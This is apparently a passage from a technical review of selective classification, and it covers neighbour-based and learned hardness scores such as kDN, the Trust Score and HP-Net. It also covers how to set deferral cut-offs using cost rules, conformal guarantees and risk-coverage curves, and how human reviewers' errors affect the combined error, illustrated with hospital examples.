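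Tree depth had the highest correlations because its two versions are nearly the same number, which is no reason to choose it. In the 2014 study, it correlated with the algorithms' errors much less strongly than kDN did. kDN, CLD and DCP depend heavily on the label, so their label-free versions correlated with them less strongly, especially at the two hospitals, where wrong labels and overlapping patients were more common.

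When Ueda and colleagues plotted neighbour entropy against kDN on the artificial data, the two rose together up to the middle of the scale, and then entropy fell while kDN kept rising, as they had expected. Past the middle, more and more of the neighbours belong to another class, and if they all belong to the same one, the neighbourhood is uniform again. As in the ten-blue case, an outlier without its label looks like an ordinary member of the class around it.

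The correlations are an indirect test for deferral, because they measure agreement with kDN and the other original measures rather than with the classifier's errors. A label-free score that disagrees with kDN can be better or worse for deferral. If a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for a patient, the patient's kDN may be 1 although the classifier was right, and a low label-free score is then better. If the patient is a true outlier, the low score fails to flag the classifier's error. Ueda and colleagues left the use of these scores for rejecting predictions to future work.

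Some of the same researchers took that step a year later. In *Classification with Reject Option: Building Meta-models to Predict Classification Error*, Ueda, Valeriano and colleagues (2025) computed a set of label-free hardness measures for each input and trained a second model to predict from them whether the classifier would be wrong. The system rejects a prediction when the second model predicts an error. This raised accuracy on the accepted inputs in two artificial and two medical data sets. It is the closest test so far of deferral based on label-free hardness, but any rule that picks out errors better than chance raises accuracy on the remaining inputs. A harder test is whether the system beats a cut-off on the classifier's own confidence at the same coverage.

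DESlib, a Python library of dynamic selection methods, already uses hardness to route inputs whose true labels are unknown. Its *Instance Hardness* documentation lists one function that computes kDN from labels and another that rates a new sample as hard when the classes around it overlap. The library uses the second function to choose between nearest neighbours and dynamic selection for classifying the sample, much as Cruz and colleagues had proposed.

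### The Trust Score

The best-known neighbour-based score that takes the prediction into account is the Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define as:

Trust Score(x) = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest stored example. Suppose the classifier predicts that a patient will go home, the most similar patient who went home is at distance 1, and the most similar patient who needed a bed is at distance 3. The Trust Score is 3/1, or 3. If the classifier had predicted that the patient would need a bed, the score would be 1/3, and a low score is a reason to defer.

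The Trust Score is essentially N2 with the predicted label in place of the true one. If the Trust Score is t, that version of N2 equals 1 / (1 + t), so the two rank inputs in opposite order. Jiang and colleagues also filter out outliers. For each class, they measure how far each stored example is from its tenth nearest neighbour in the class, then discard a chosen share of the class, starting with the most isolated examples. The filter should make the score less sensitive than N2 to a single mislabelled neighbour.

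They tested the Trust Score on five standard data sets with relatively few features, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on each. They ranked the test examples by Trust Score and, separately, by the classifier's own confidence, then measured how many of the lowest-ranked examples the classifier had got wrong. The lowest-ranked examples consistently included more errors when ranked by Trust Score.

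It also beat a baseline that ignores the prediction and only compares the distances to the two nearest classes, which amounts to the adapted N2 that Ueda and colleagues later used. This is the most useful result for choosing among the substitutes, because it suggests that the prediction adds information about errors. However, the result only covers distances to single neighbours, and none of these studies compared prediction disagreement with neighbour entropy in the same way. The outlier filter may also account for some of the difference.

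When the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits for longer, its accuracy rose and the Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank. The score gave little or no improvement on four larger image collections, and the researchers describe the result on the collection with 100 classes as essentially negative. A hospital that works with tables of symptoms and test results therefore has more reason to try the score than one that works with X-rays.

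Jiang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that with enough data a high Trust Score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class given the features, so no classifier using those features can be more accurate, but it still errs where the classes overlap. If 60% of patients with a given record go home, it predicts "home" for all of them and is wrong for about 40%. A low Trust Score can therefore help identify predictions that differ from the Bayes-optimal one, but a hospital also wants to defer predictions that match it and are still little better than a coin toss.

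### A hardness network trained with the classifier

Wang and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, trained a second neural network to predict which images a classifier would find hard. The second network, called HP-Net, receives the same image as the classifier and outputs a hardness s between 0 and 1. Its loss on a training image is:

loss = −[p ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln s]

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The loss is smallest when HP-Net's output s equals 1 − p, so if the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.3, HP-Net learns to output 0.7. Since 1 − p is instance hardness for a single model, HP-Net learns to predict hardness for the classifier in use. It needs the true labels only in training.

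The researchers alternate between training the two networks. When they train the classifier, they multiply its loss on each image by s, which gives hard images more weight. Then they hold the classifier fixed and update HP-Net to match the classifier's new performance. Once both networks have converged, they remove the hardest training images and fine-tune the classifier on the rest. In use, the system rejects any image whose predicted hardness is above a cut-off.

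On a collection of indoor scenes, with the cut-off set to reject 5% of the training images, this system reached 75.4% accuracy on the test images it accepted, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary classifier that rejected images by confidence. The gap closed as rejection increased. Wang and Vasconcelos write that their system always outperforms the ordinary classifier, but at 25% rejection their system reached 82.9% and the ordinary classifier 83.0%. Results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, followed the same pattern. The gain was bigger with a stronger classifier on ImageNet, where their system's accuracy went from 93% to 97% when it rejected about 10% of the images, while the ordinary version reached 95%.

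These comparisons may also be made at unequal coverage, because a cut-off that rejects 5% of the training images may reject a different share of the test images, and that share may differ between hardness and confidence. If HP-Net rejected more test images at the same setting, some of its lead would come from lower coverage. HP-Net also learns from the classifier's probabilities on the classifier's own training images, some of which may look easy only because the classifier has memorised them.

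The two networks worked best with the same architecture and separate weights. When they shared their early layers, the classifier's accuracy on the indoor scenes fell from 72.3% to 67.6% with no inputs rejected. The researchers conclude that predicting hardness and predicting the class are different tasks and that a classifier should not assess itself. The first conclusion seems fair, but the second needs more evidence, because the classifier's accuracy does not directly measure how well the hardness scores found errors.

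### Comparisons with the classifier's confidence

A hospital gets the classifier's confidence with no extra work, so another score is worth computing only if it performs better. Results from later studies are mixed.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found that confidence, the Trust Score and its own method were about equally good at detecting ordinary errors. In one experiment, confidence and the Trust Score both accepted every input in a set of Gaussian noise, a false positive rate of 100%. This result is a reason not to rely on the distance ratio to catch novel inputs, despite its behaviour in theory.

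Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) made the broadest medical comparison in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, testing nine scores on six image datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat plain confidence, and this held when they repeated most of the tests with two other network architectures. The Trust Score did well on four datasets but much worse on the other two, images of kidney cells and chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. On those two, the network's internal features separated the classes less cleanly, so the nearest stored images were less informative.

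The nine scores included ConfidNet, a learned predictor similar to HP-Net. Corbière, Thome and colleagues designed it in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) to estimate the probability that a trained classifier gives to the true class, which is one minus the input's hardness for that classifier. ConfidNet did not consistently beat confidence either. Bernhardt and colleagues did not test HP-Net, so this is only indirect evidence against it. They also tested averaging three networks, which raised accuracy but did not consistently improve error detection once they controlled for the higher accuracy.

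Confidence does this well partly because deferral depends only on the order of the scores. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) criticises confidence for being unduly high, but high values don't make deferral worse if errors still score lower than correct predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, while the second's is squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The second model is overconfident, yet both separate errors from correct predictions equally well, with an AUC of 0.82. The hospital would only need a different cut-off. The X-rays without drains are a worse problem because confidence is high for the wrong patients, which changes the order.

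The benchmark doesn't show whether a neighbour-based score would help those patients, because it averages over all test images, and a score that is no better overall could still catch a group of errors that confidence misses. Plain confidence also missed a very high share of the errors in most of the collections, even at a cut-off that would send a fifth of the correct predictions to review.

A score may be useful as a supplement to confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a scoring function on both the classifier's output and the input's neighbours. The combination outperformed the Trust Score and versions that used only one of the two. This is the more promising route because confidence and neighbours can each supply information the other lacks. However, training the scoring function requires labelled data, and the function may need retraining whenever the classifier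 changes.

### Where to look for neighbours

All the neighbour-based scores depend on how the hospital measures the distance between patients. It can use the raw features or internal features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an input on the way to its prediction. Training shapes the internal features to separate the classes, which makes some differences between inputs larger and others smaller. The same patient can therefore have different neighbours under the internal features than under the raw ones.

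Suppose a network that predicts who needs a hospital bed has learned to rely on blood oxygen and ignore age. A new patient is 70 and has an oxygen level of 96. The reference set includes a 72-year-old with a level of 90 and a 40-year-old with a level of 96. The 72-year-old is closer if distance is measured on the raw numbers (about 6, against 30), but the 40-year-old is closer if it is measured on the network's internal features, because the 40-year-old differs from the new patient only in age, which the network ignores.

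If age doesn't affect who needs a bed, the internal features find better neighbours. But if older patients do worse at the same oxygen level, the network will make errors on them, and its internal features will match them with younger patients who went home. Neighbour entropy and prediction disagreement would then both be low, so the score would fail to flag the patients the classifier gets wrong. Neighbours chosen by raw features would at least include other older patients, some of whom needed a bed.

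Internal features are still often informative. For *iStructTab*, a vote of the nearest neighbours in the model's internal features was right 79.1% of the time with k = 1 and 85.7% with k = 20, compared with 85.17% for the model's own predictions. But an accurate vote does not necessarily help with deferral. If the vote and the model are wrong about the same lesions, prediction disagreement catches none of the errors. These accuracies do not show how often the vote is right when the model is wrong.

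In a pilot study of text classification, *GCUL* (2026) plotted a language model's internal features and found that the misclassified texts formed a compact cluster, which a straight boundary could separate from the rest. If a hospital's errors cluster like this, it could score a new patient by how many of her neighbours the classifier got wrong, instead of by the neighbours' labels. The missed collapsed lungs clustered only loosely, so the hospital would have to check for such clusters in its own data.

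Jiang and colleagues report that later layers generally work better for the Trust Score, but the choice among the last layers made little difference on their image collections. Their method can also use features from a model trained without labels. Such features could avoid the problems of raw pixels and some of the classifier's blind spots, so they are worth testing for X-rays.

The choice also affects how much computation the search needs. A simple exact search compares the new input with every stored example on every feature. For a reference set the size of the pneumothorax study's collection (112,120 X-rays), comparing images of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 5.6 billion comparisons of single numbers per patient. Using 512 internal features reduces this to about 57 million, and using 20 reduces it to about 2.2 million. For their larger image collections, Jiang and colleagues compressed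 the internal features to 20 numbers and skipped the outlier filter, which requires a neighbour search for every stored example. They note that an approximate search would also work.

Even the slowest of these searches is probably fast enough for a hospital that scores a few hundred X-rays a day. Speed matters more for a system that handles millions of inputs, such as an email filter. A learned predictor like HP-Net avoids the search but adds a second network that must run on every input. Neither approach requires changes to the classifier, except that Wang and Vasconcelos train theirs together with HP-Net.

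## Setting the threshold and measuring the result

A hardness score ranks patients, but the hospital must still decide where in the ranking a reviewer takes over. To choose well, it needs to know how often the classifier is wrong at each level of the score, the consequences of those errors, and the resources reviews require.

### Estimating the error rate at each score

The procedure has four steps.

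1. Take labelled cases that are in neither the training data nor the reference set, and compute the classifier's prediction and the score for each.
2. Group the cases by score.
3. Divide the number of errors in each group by the number of cases to estimate the group's error rate.
4. Choose the cut-off from these rates.

The reference set should not contain any test cases. If a test case is in it, that case's nearest neighbour is itself, with the true label attached. A wrong prediction then always disagrees with at least one neighbour, so error detection looks better in the test than it will be for new patients. A second X-ray of the same patient can have nearly the same effect, so all of a patient's images should go into either the test data or the reference set.

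The table gives an invented example with 1,000 held-out patients, scored by prediction disagreement with k = 5. The last two columns show the results if the hospital defers every patient with the row's score or higher.

| Prediction disagreement | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 7 | 1% | 0% | none accepted |
| 0.2 | 120 | 6 | 5% | 70% | 1.0% |
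| 0.4 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 82% | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 90% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 25 | 50% | 95% | 4.7% |

Without deferral, the classifier misclassifies 70 of the 1,000 patients, or 7%. Deferring patients with a hardness score of 0.6 or higher sends 100 to review and catches 45 of the errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 requires another 80 reviews and catches only 12 more errors.

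Like kDN, prediction disagreement is not a probability of error. Patients with a score of 0.4 have an error rate of 15% here. This mismatch doesn't matter as long as the error rate rises with the score. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call a score "proper" if it never ranks a riskier input below a safer one, and they prove that a proper score is enough to build the best possible deferral rule for a given classifier. Prediction disagreement may not be proper when the classifier is much better than a vote of the neighbours. Patients with a score of 0.8 or more might then have a lower error rate than those at 0.6, in which case the hospital should choose which groups to defer by their error rates.

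The estimates are also rough, because few of the thousand labelled cases have the middling scores where the cut-off is likely to fall. With 12 errors among 80 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 9% to 24%. For the group at 0.2, with 6 errors among 120, it is about 2% to 10%.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the classifier has a probability e of being wrong about a patient. If an error costs C_error, acting on the prediction has an expected cost of e × C_error. If a review costs C_review and the reviewer is always right, deferring costs exactly C_review. Deferring is cheaper when e × C_error is greater than C_review, which gives:

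defer when e > C_review / C_error

Under Chow's rule, if a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the hospital should defer every patient whose chance of a wrong prediction is above 10%. In the table, that means everyone with a score of 0.4 or more, since the error rate is 15% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.2. If the reviewer can also make mistakes, each deferral is worth less, so fewer patients would be deferred.

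Comparing total losses confirms the choice of 0.4 as the cut-off. If an error counts as 1 and a review as 0.1, this cut-off gives a loss of 31, from 13 accepted errors and 180 reviews. The loss is 35 with a cut-off of 0.6, 37 with 0.2, 70 with no deferral, and 100 if every case is deferred. Someone who mistook the score for a probability and deferred every case scoring above 0.1 would end up with the 0.2 cut-off.

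The totals for the three middle cut-offs are close, so the rough estimates have little effect here. If the true error rate at 0.4 were 9% instead of 15%, deferring those 80 patients would add 8 to the total and accepting them would add 7.2. When a group's error rate is near the cost ratio, the two options add nearly the same amount, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference per patient.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so it is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. They recommend deriving the threshold from the costs and the classifier's measured true and false positive rates. Counting errors in held-out groups also avoids this problem, because it doesn't assume the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

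Some errors are usually worse than others. Suppose giving a patient an unnecessary hospital bed is 5 times as bad as a review, and sending home a patient who needed a bed is 50 times as bad. When the classifier predicts "home", the hospital should defer if the chance that the patient needs a bed is above 1/50, or 2%. When it predicts "bed", the hospital should defer if the chance that the patient doesn't need one is above 1/5, or 20%. The hospital therefore needs a separate table and cut-off for each predicted class. Hendrickx and colleagues note that several thresholds give finer control but take more data to set. The groups in the invented table are already small.

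The hard part in practice is naming the costs. Valeriano and colleagues chose weights instead. For each confidence cut-off from 0.5 to 1, in steps of 0.02, they computed:

cost = 4 × (1 − F1) + share of cases rejected + (1 − mean confidence)

F1 here is the average of the two classes' F1 scores on the validation data. The researchers averaged the results over five random splits, picked the cut-off with the lowest cost, and then tested the model on separate data. With these weights, one more percentage point of F1 justifies rejecting up to four more percentage points of the cases, if mean confidence stays the same. The researchers call the weights a reasonable starting point, and they are hard to defend as more than that, because the factor of 4 isn't based on the harm of a wrong decision. The confidence term also seems out of place in a deferral rule, because it lowers the cost when the model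 is more confident, whether or not it is right.

### Reviewer capacity

Many hospitals have a fixed number of radiologists, so they can't choose how many cases to review. They can rank the held-out patients by hardness score and set the cut-off to defer the share of cases that their radiologists can handle.

Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is best whether the hospital wants to minimise total cost, minimise accepted error at a required coverage, or maximise coverage at a permitted accepted error. The rule defers the inputs whose chance of error is above a cut-off, and only the cut-off depends on the goal.

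When a score has only six possible values, many inputs can fall exactly at the cut-off, and a random draw may be needed to choose which of them to defer. Suppose the reviewers can take 140 of the 1,000 patients in the table. Deferring everyone at 0.6 or above sends them 100 patients, and deferring everyone at 0.4 or above sends them 180. The optimal rule defers everyone at 0.6 or above and a random half of the 80 patients at 0.4. Coverage is then 86%, and accepted error is about 2.2%. Ranking those 80 patients by the classifier's confidence would probably be better than choosing at random.

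A limit on review capacity also implies a cost per review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best classifier under a limit on the abstention rate is also the best one for some fixed cost of abstaining. A hospital that reviews 100 of the 1,000 patients leaves those with a score of 0.4 to the classifier, despite a 15% chance of error, but reviews those with a score of 0.6, where the chance is 40%. It is acting as if a review costs between 15% and 40% as much as an error. If its managers believe that a review costs only 10% as much, they should pay for more reviews, since the next 80 would catch 12 errors, or about one in every seven.

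The review workload varies from day to day even when the cut-off is fixed. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day and defers 10% of them on average will occasionally defer 28 or more by chance alone. It needs spare review capacity or a rule for which patients can wait.

### A guaranteed error rate

A regulator may instead require that accepted error stay below a target such as 2%. In the table, a cut-off at 0.4 gives 1.6%, but 13 errors among 820 patients are also compatible with a true rate as high as 2.5%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. A cut-off at 0.2 gives 7 errors among 700 patients, which lowers that limit to about 1.9%. To be reasonably sure of meeting the 2% target, the hospital would have to defer 30% of its patients instead of 18%. Even this is slightly optimistic, because trying several cut-offs on the same data makes it more likely that one of them meets the target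 by luck.

Franc and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a trained classifier and any uncertainty score to find a cut-off that meets an error target with a chosen probability. The score could be prediction disagreement.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues get their guarantee from conformal prediction, the method that outputs a set of plausible labels. It starts with a measure of how strange an example is, such as its distance to the nearest stored example with the same label. For a new patient, the method tries each label in turn. It computes how strange she would be with that label, then the share of all examples, including her, that are at least as strange. This share is the label's p-value. Suppose there are 100 examples including her. If 60 are at least as strange as she would be with the label "home", that label's p-value is 0.6. If only 3 are at least as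 strange when her label is "bed", the p-value of "bed" is 0.03.

For each patient, the method keeps the set of labels whose p-values are above a level ε that the user picks. With ε = 0.05, this patient's set contains only "home", so the hospital acts on that prediction. It defers patients whose set contains both labels or neither. In the strictest version of the method, the set omits the true label with probability exactly ε.

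The level ε is not the accepted error. A set with both labels can't miss the true one, and an empty set always does. All the other misses come from sets with a single label, so:

accepted error = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

Suppose ε is 0.05 and 1,000 new patients produce 800 single-label sets, 190 double sets and 10 empty ones. About 50 sets should miss the true label. Ten of these are the empty sets, which leaves about 40 errors among the 800 accepted predictions, or 5%. With 500 single-label sets and 500 double ones, all of the roughly 50 errors would be among the 500 accepted predictions, and their error rate would be about 10%. The researchers note that earlier studies used inconsistent formulas for this rate.

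The hospital can use the formula to estimate accepted error for every possible ε before it knows any new patient's outcome, because it can count empty and single-label sets without the true labels.

The guarantee requires past and future patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new scanner or disease variant that appears after the hospital sets the rule breaks this assumption, because later patients then differ systematically from earlier ones. The guarantee doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution or the classifier to be accurate, though a poor classifier produces more double sets.

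In practice, the hospital would fix the model and compare each new patient with a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases that it kept out of training. An unlucky calibration set can make the error rate higher than ε. To guard against this, the researchers run the method at a lower level:

lowered ε = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h))

Here h is the size of the calibration set and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With h = 500 and δ = 0.05, the hospital has to subtract about 0.055, so it can't guarantee an overall error of 5%. Reducing the subtraction to 0.01 takes about 15,000 labelled cases. The paper also uses the lowered level in its bound on accepted error, which appears to be a slip. The guarantee is that the overall error is at most the original ε, so the bound should use the original ε, which makes it weaker than the paper states.

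Some deferral rates may also be impossible to achieve. When the researchers tested the nearest-neighbour distance on a data set of 1,055 chemicals, starting with 100 stored examples, at most about 40% of the predictions were single-label sets at any ε, so a user would have to defer at least about 60%. A random forest could reach very low error rates on a collection of emails, but it might have to reject an unacceptable share of the inputs.

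kDN could itself serve as the measure of strangeness, although the paper does not test it. The missing label is no obstacle here, because the method tries each one. If four of a patient's five nearest neighbours went home, her kDN is 0.2 with the label "home" and 0.8 with the label "bed". The drawback is that the resulting prediction is the neighbours' majority label, so the hospital would be replacing its classifier instead of checking it.

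The guarantee is also an average over all patients. The hospital can make it hold separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as women and men, by calibrating each group on its own cases. The guarantee can't give the exact accepted error for patients who have the disease, because nobody knows how many of the empty sets belong to them. For collapsed lungs without drains, the hospital could calibrate X-rays without a drain as their own group, but it still wouldn't know the accepted error among the collapsed lungs in that group.

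*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a two-stage method intended to control coverage and error together. The first stage selects cases by a confidence score to reach a chosen coverage. The second applies a conformal method to those cases and outputs a set of labels for each, so a selected case may still have several possible labels and need a person to decide.

### Risk-coverage curves

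A hospital that hasn't chosen a cut-off can compare scores across all possible cut-offs using risk-coverage curves, which plot accepted error against coverage. For each score, the hospital sorts the test cases from safest to riskiest and computes the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on up to all of them. In the invented table, the error falls from 7% at full coverage to 2.8% at 90% coverage and 1% at 70%. A lower curve is better. If patients were deferred at random, the error would stay at about 7% throughout.

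Random deferral is easy to beat, so the plot should always include a curve for the classifier's plain confidence. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the highest calibrated class probability as the standard baseline, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the same kind of score a popular method. In Bernhardt and colleagues' medical tests, no other score consistently beat plain confidence.

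Theory also supports this baseline. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, one minus the highest probability would be the patient's true chance of a wrong prediction. Franc and colleagues' result then implies that no score computed from the same features could do better than confidence at any coverage. A neighbour-based score can help only where the classifier's probabilities rank patients' chances of error incorrectly, as they may with the untreated lungs. If deferring by confidence gave 2.5% accepted error at 90% coverage on the invented data, compared with 2.8% for prediction disagreement, that would be a reason to drop the neighbour search, or at least to use it only together with confidence.

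The comparison has to use the same classifier and the same test cases. Otherwise a lower curve may only mean that one classifier makes fewer errors to begin with.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average accepted error over all coverage levels. Suppose there are four test cases and the classifier gets one wrong. If the score ranks the error as the riskiest case, the accepted error is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 at the four coverage levels, and the average is 0.06. If the score ranks it as the safest, the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. The first few cases have a large effect on this average, although a hospital is unlikely to install a classifier to decide only a quarter of its cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites a reweighted area from 2024 that reduces this bias towards low coverage. For a hospital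 that knows roughly how many cases it can review, the accepted error at the corresponding coverage is more useful than any area.

Areas from different papers may not be comparable either. The Pap smear study starts its curve at one test case instead of at zero coverage and divides by the width of that range, which makes its values slightly larger than unnormalised areas. It also warns against pooling results from several models whose confidence was calibrated separately. A confidence of 0.9 can mean different things in different models, so the pooled area can differ appreciably from the average of the models' separate areas.

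Another summary measure that Hendrickx and colleagues describe counts a case as a success if the system accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. This measure is harsh on deferral. In the table, a cut-off at 0.6 scores 92%, a cut-off at 0.4 scores 86.4%, and never deferring scores 93%. An unnecessary review counts as much as an undetected error, so deferring a group raises the score only if the classifier is wrong about more than half of it. This is Chow's rule with a cost ratio of 0.5, at which a hospital with a good two-class classifier would never defer.

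### A cut-off fixed by the nearest error

In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) propose a cut-off for each class that is meant to let no errors through. Their networks output a probability for each of ten classes. For each class, they average these outputs over the training images that the network classified correctly, and call the average the class's centroid. The cut-off for the class is the smallest distance from the centroid to the output of any wrong prediction in the training data. Any output at that distance or beyond goes to a person.

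The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Only 4 of the 9,838 correct test predictions on MNIST were at or beyond the cut-off, as were 4 of the 9,873 on CIFAR-10. The rule would therefore send about 0.04% of correct predictions to human review unnecessarily on each dataset. The researchers expect predictions below the cut-off to be 100% accurate.

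However, their MNIST figures suggest that they measured the distance to the centroid of the image's true class, which is unknown for a new image. The right and wrong predictions they list for zero add up to 980, the number of zeros in the test set, and the totals for the other digits match too. The cut-offs, all between 0.68 and 0.73, also support this reading. A wrong prediction gives some other digit at least as much probability as the true one, so its output is at least 0.71 away from an output that gives the true digit a probability of 1. The cut-offs therefore roughly mark the point where a prediction becomes wrong, and few correct predictions could lie beyond them.

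In use, the hospital would have to measure the distance to the centroid of the predicted class. A confident error would be very close to that centroid, so it would not be sent for review. The rule that *iStructTab* tested had the same flaw. Sikar and colleagues also don't compare their distance with plain confidence.

Even with the true labels, the guarantee of no errors fails on the MNIST test images. The cut-off for the digit 3 is 0.7139, but the nearest wrong prediction in the test data is at 0.7102. The nearest wrong predictions for 4 and 9 also fall below their cut-offs (0.7073 against 0.7139 for 4, and 0.6968 against 0.7179 for 9). At least three errors would therefore count as safe.

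This is to be expected, because the cut-off depends on a single case. The next batch of errors may well include a smaller distance than the smallest among the 112 training errors. A single wrong label can also ruin the cut-off, because a correct and confident prediction then counts as an error and lowers the cut-off to its own distance. Hendrickx and colleagues mention a similar heuristic from 2000, which sets the threshold to reject every training example that the model gets wrong. That heuristic has a further weakness, because models usually make fewer errors on their training data than on new data.

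A cut-off at the lowest-scoring error would be useless on the invented table. Seven of the errors have a prediction disagreement of 0, so the hospital would have to defer all 1,000 patients. If by chance those seven errors had not occurred, the hospital would have accepted all 700 decisions at that score as safe, even though zero errors in 700 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.4%.

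## Checking what human reviewers add

The calculations so far mostly treated reviewers as always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and probably more of them on the cases that a hardness score selects. To find out whether deferral helps patients, a hospital has to count everyone's mistakes:

combined error = (classifier's errors on accepted inputs + reviewers' errors on deferred inputs) / all inputs

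*Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls this quantity the "system error".

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the classifier's error rate on a group of patients is e and the reviewers' error rate on the same patients is r. Each review then prevents e − r errors on average, and Chow's rule becomes:

defer when e > r + C_review / C_error

In the invented table of 1,000 patients, the classifier misclassified 12 of the 80 patients with a score of 0.4. A reviewer who misclassifies 20% of them would make 16 errors, so the hospital would pay for 80 reviews and get four more errors. Among the 50 patients with a score of 0.6, the classifier made 20 errors, and a reviewer with the same 20% error rate would make 10.

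The table below assumes that reviewers err on 20% of the patients in every deferred group.

| Defer at or above | Patients deferred | Accepted error | Classifier's errors | Reviewers' errors | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 7.0% | 70 | 0 | 7.0% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 4.7% | 45 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 2.8% | 25 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 180 | 1.6% | 13 | 36 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 1.0% | 7 | 60 | 6.7% |

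Accepted error keeps falling as the hospital defers more patients, but combined error is lowest at a cut-off of 0.6. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, deferring a group is worthwhile only when the classifier is wrong about more than 30% of the patients in it. The best cut-off is then also 0.6, compared with 0.4 when reviewers were perfect.

Estimating r takes many cases. If the reviewer makes 16 errors among 80 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true error rate runs from about 13% to 30%, which overlaps heavily with the classifier's interval of 9% to 24%. Testing both on the same patients helps because the comparison then depends only on the patients that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

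The hospital also needs the true outcomes, but which outcomes it can observe can depend on the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud, where nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. Similarly, a hospital that admits a patient never learns how she would have done at home.

### What a person can resolve

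Whether r is lower than e depends largely on why the cases are hard. Leitão and colleagues point out that people can use information that a model can't, either because nobody can put it in a form the model accepts or because it comes from experience. People can also learn from very few examples. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help when she can obtain context missing from the record, such as an unrecorded symptom, or when the case belongs to a rare class she knows from her training.

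When classes overlap in the evidence itself, a doctor who sees only the patient's record faces the same minimum error rate as the best possible classifier. She can do better only by getting new evidence, for example by examining the patient or ordering another test. If the deferral system shows her the same data as the classifier and gives her two minutes, it probably wastes her time on these cases.

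A neighbour-based score doesn't distinguish missing context from real class overlap, since both produce neighbours with mixed labels. A hospital could ask reviewers to record what settled each case, such as a phone call or a second scan, and stop deferring the kinds of cases where nothing helped.

### Whether the same inputs are hard for models and people

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) provides the most encouraging evidence. It compared thirteen classifiers with three sets of labels from online workers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The workers were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers between 84.5% and 90%. When the researchers sorted the images by the classifiers' confidence, the classifiers' accuracy rose with confidence at a slope of 1.00, while the workers' accuracy rose at a slope of only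 0.11. On low-confidence images, the workers were more accurate than the classifiers.

Liu and colleagues then replaced each prediction with a confidence of 0.6 or less with a worker's label. This raised every classifier's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, even though the workers were less accurate overall than the classifiers. Using a second classifier instead of a worker added at most 2.4 points, because the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers picked the 0.6 cut-off by comparing test accuracies, so the gains may be slightly overstated. Some of the workers' errors were presumably also due to carelessness, which affects easy and hard images alike and would flatten the slope. Trained radiologists might make fewer careless errors, and a larger share of their errors might be on hard cases.

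Other studies found more overlap. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), people with no machine learning experience could reliably predict which images were easy or hard for neural networks. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues found that images people take longer to recognise are less robust to attack (*Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*). *L-WISE* (2024) predicts people's error rates on images from the score that a network gives the true class. This works much better with a network trained to resist adversarial examples than with an ordinary one, so the cases that are hard for an ordinary classifier may be a poor guide to which cases are hard for a reviewer.

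Liu and colleagues found that the classifiers struggled with images that were hard for people, as measured by how long people took and how often they disagreed. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reports that people mostly confused similar categories, such as cats and dogs, on the images they found hardest, and that almost all the networks did better than people on hard images. The networks' advantage is partly due to the study defining hard images as the ones that people got wrong.

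The best test for deferral uses images that a model has deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to tell whether there is an animal in the picture. Their system deferred the roughly 1% of images with middling model scores. The researchers showed 80 of these to each of 198 online participants, chosen so that the model was right on about half of the images. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

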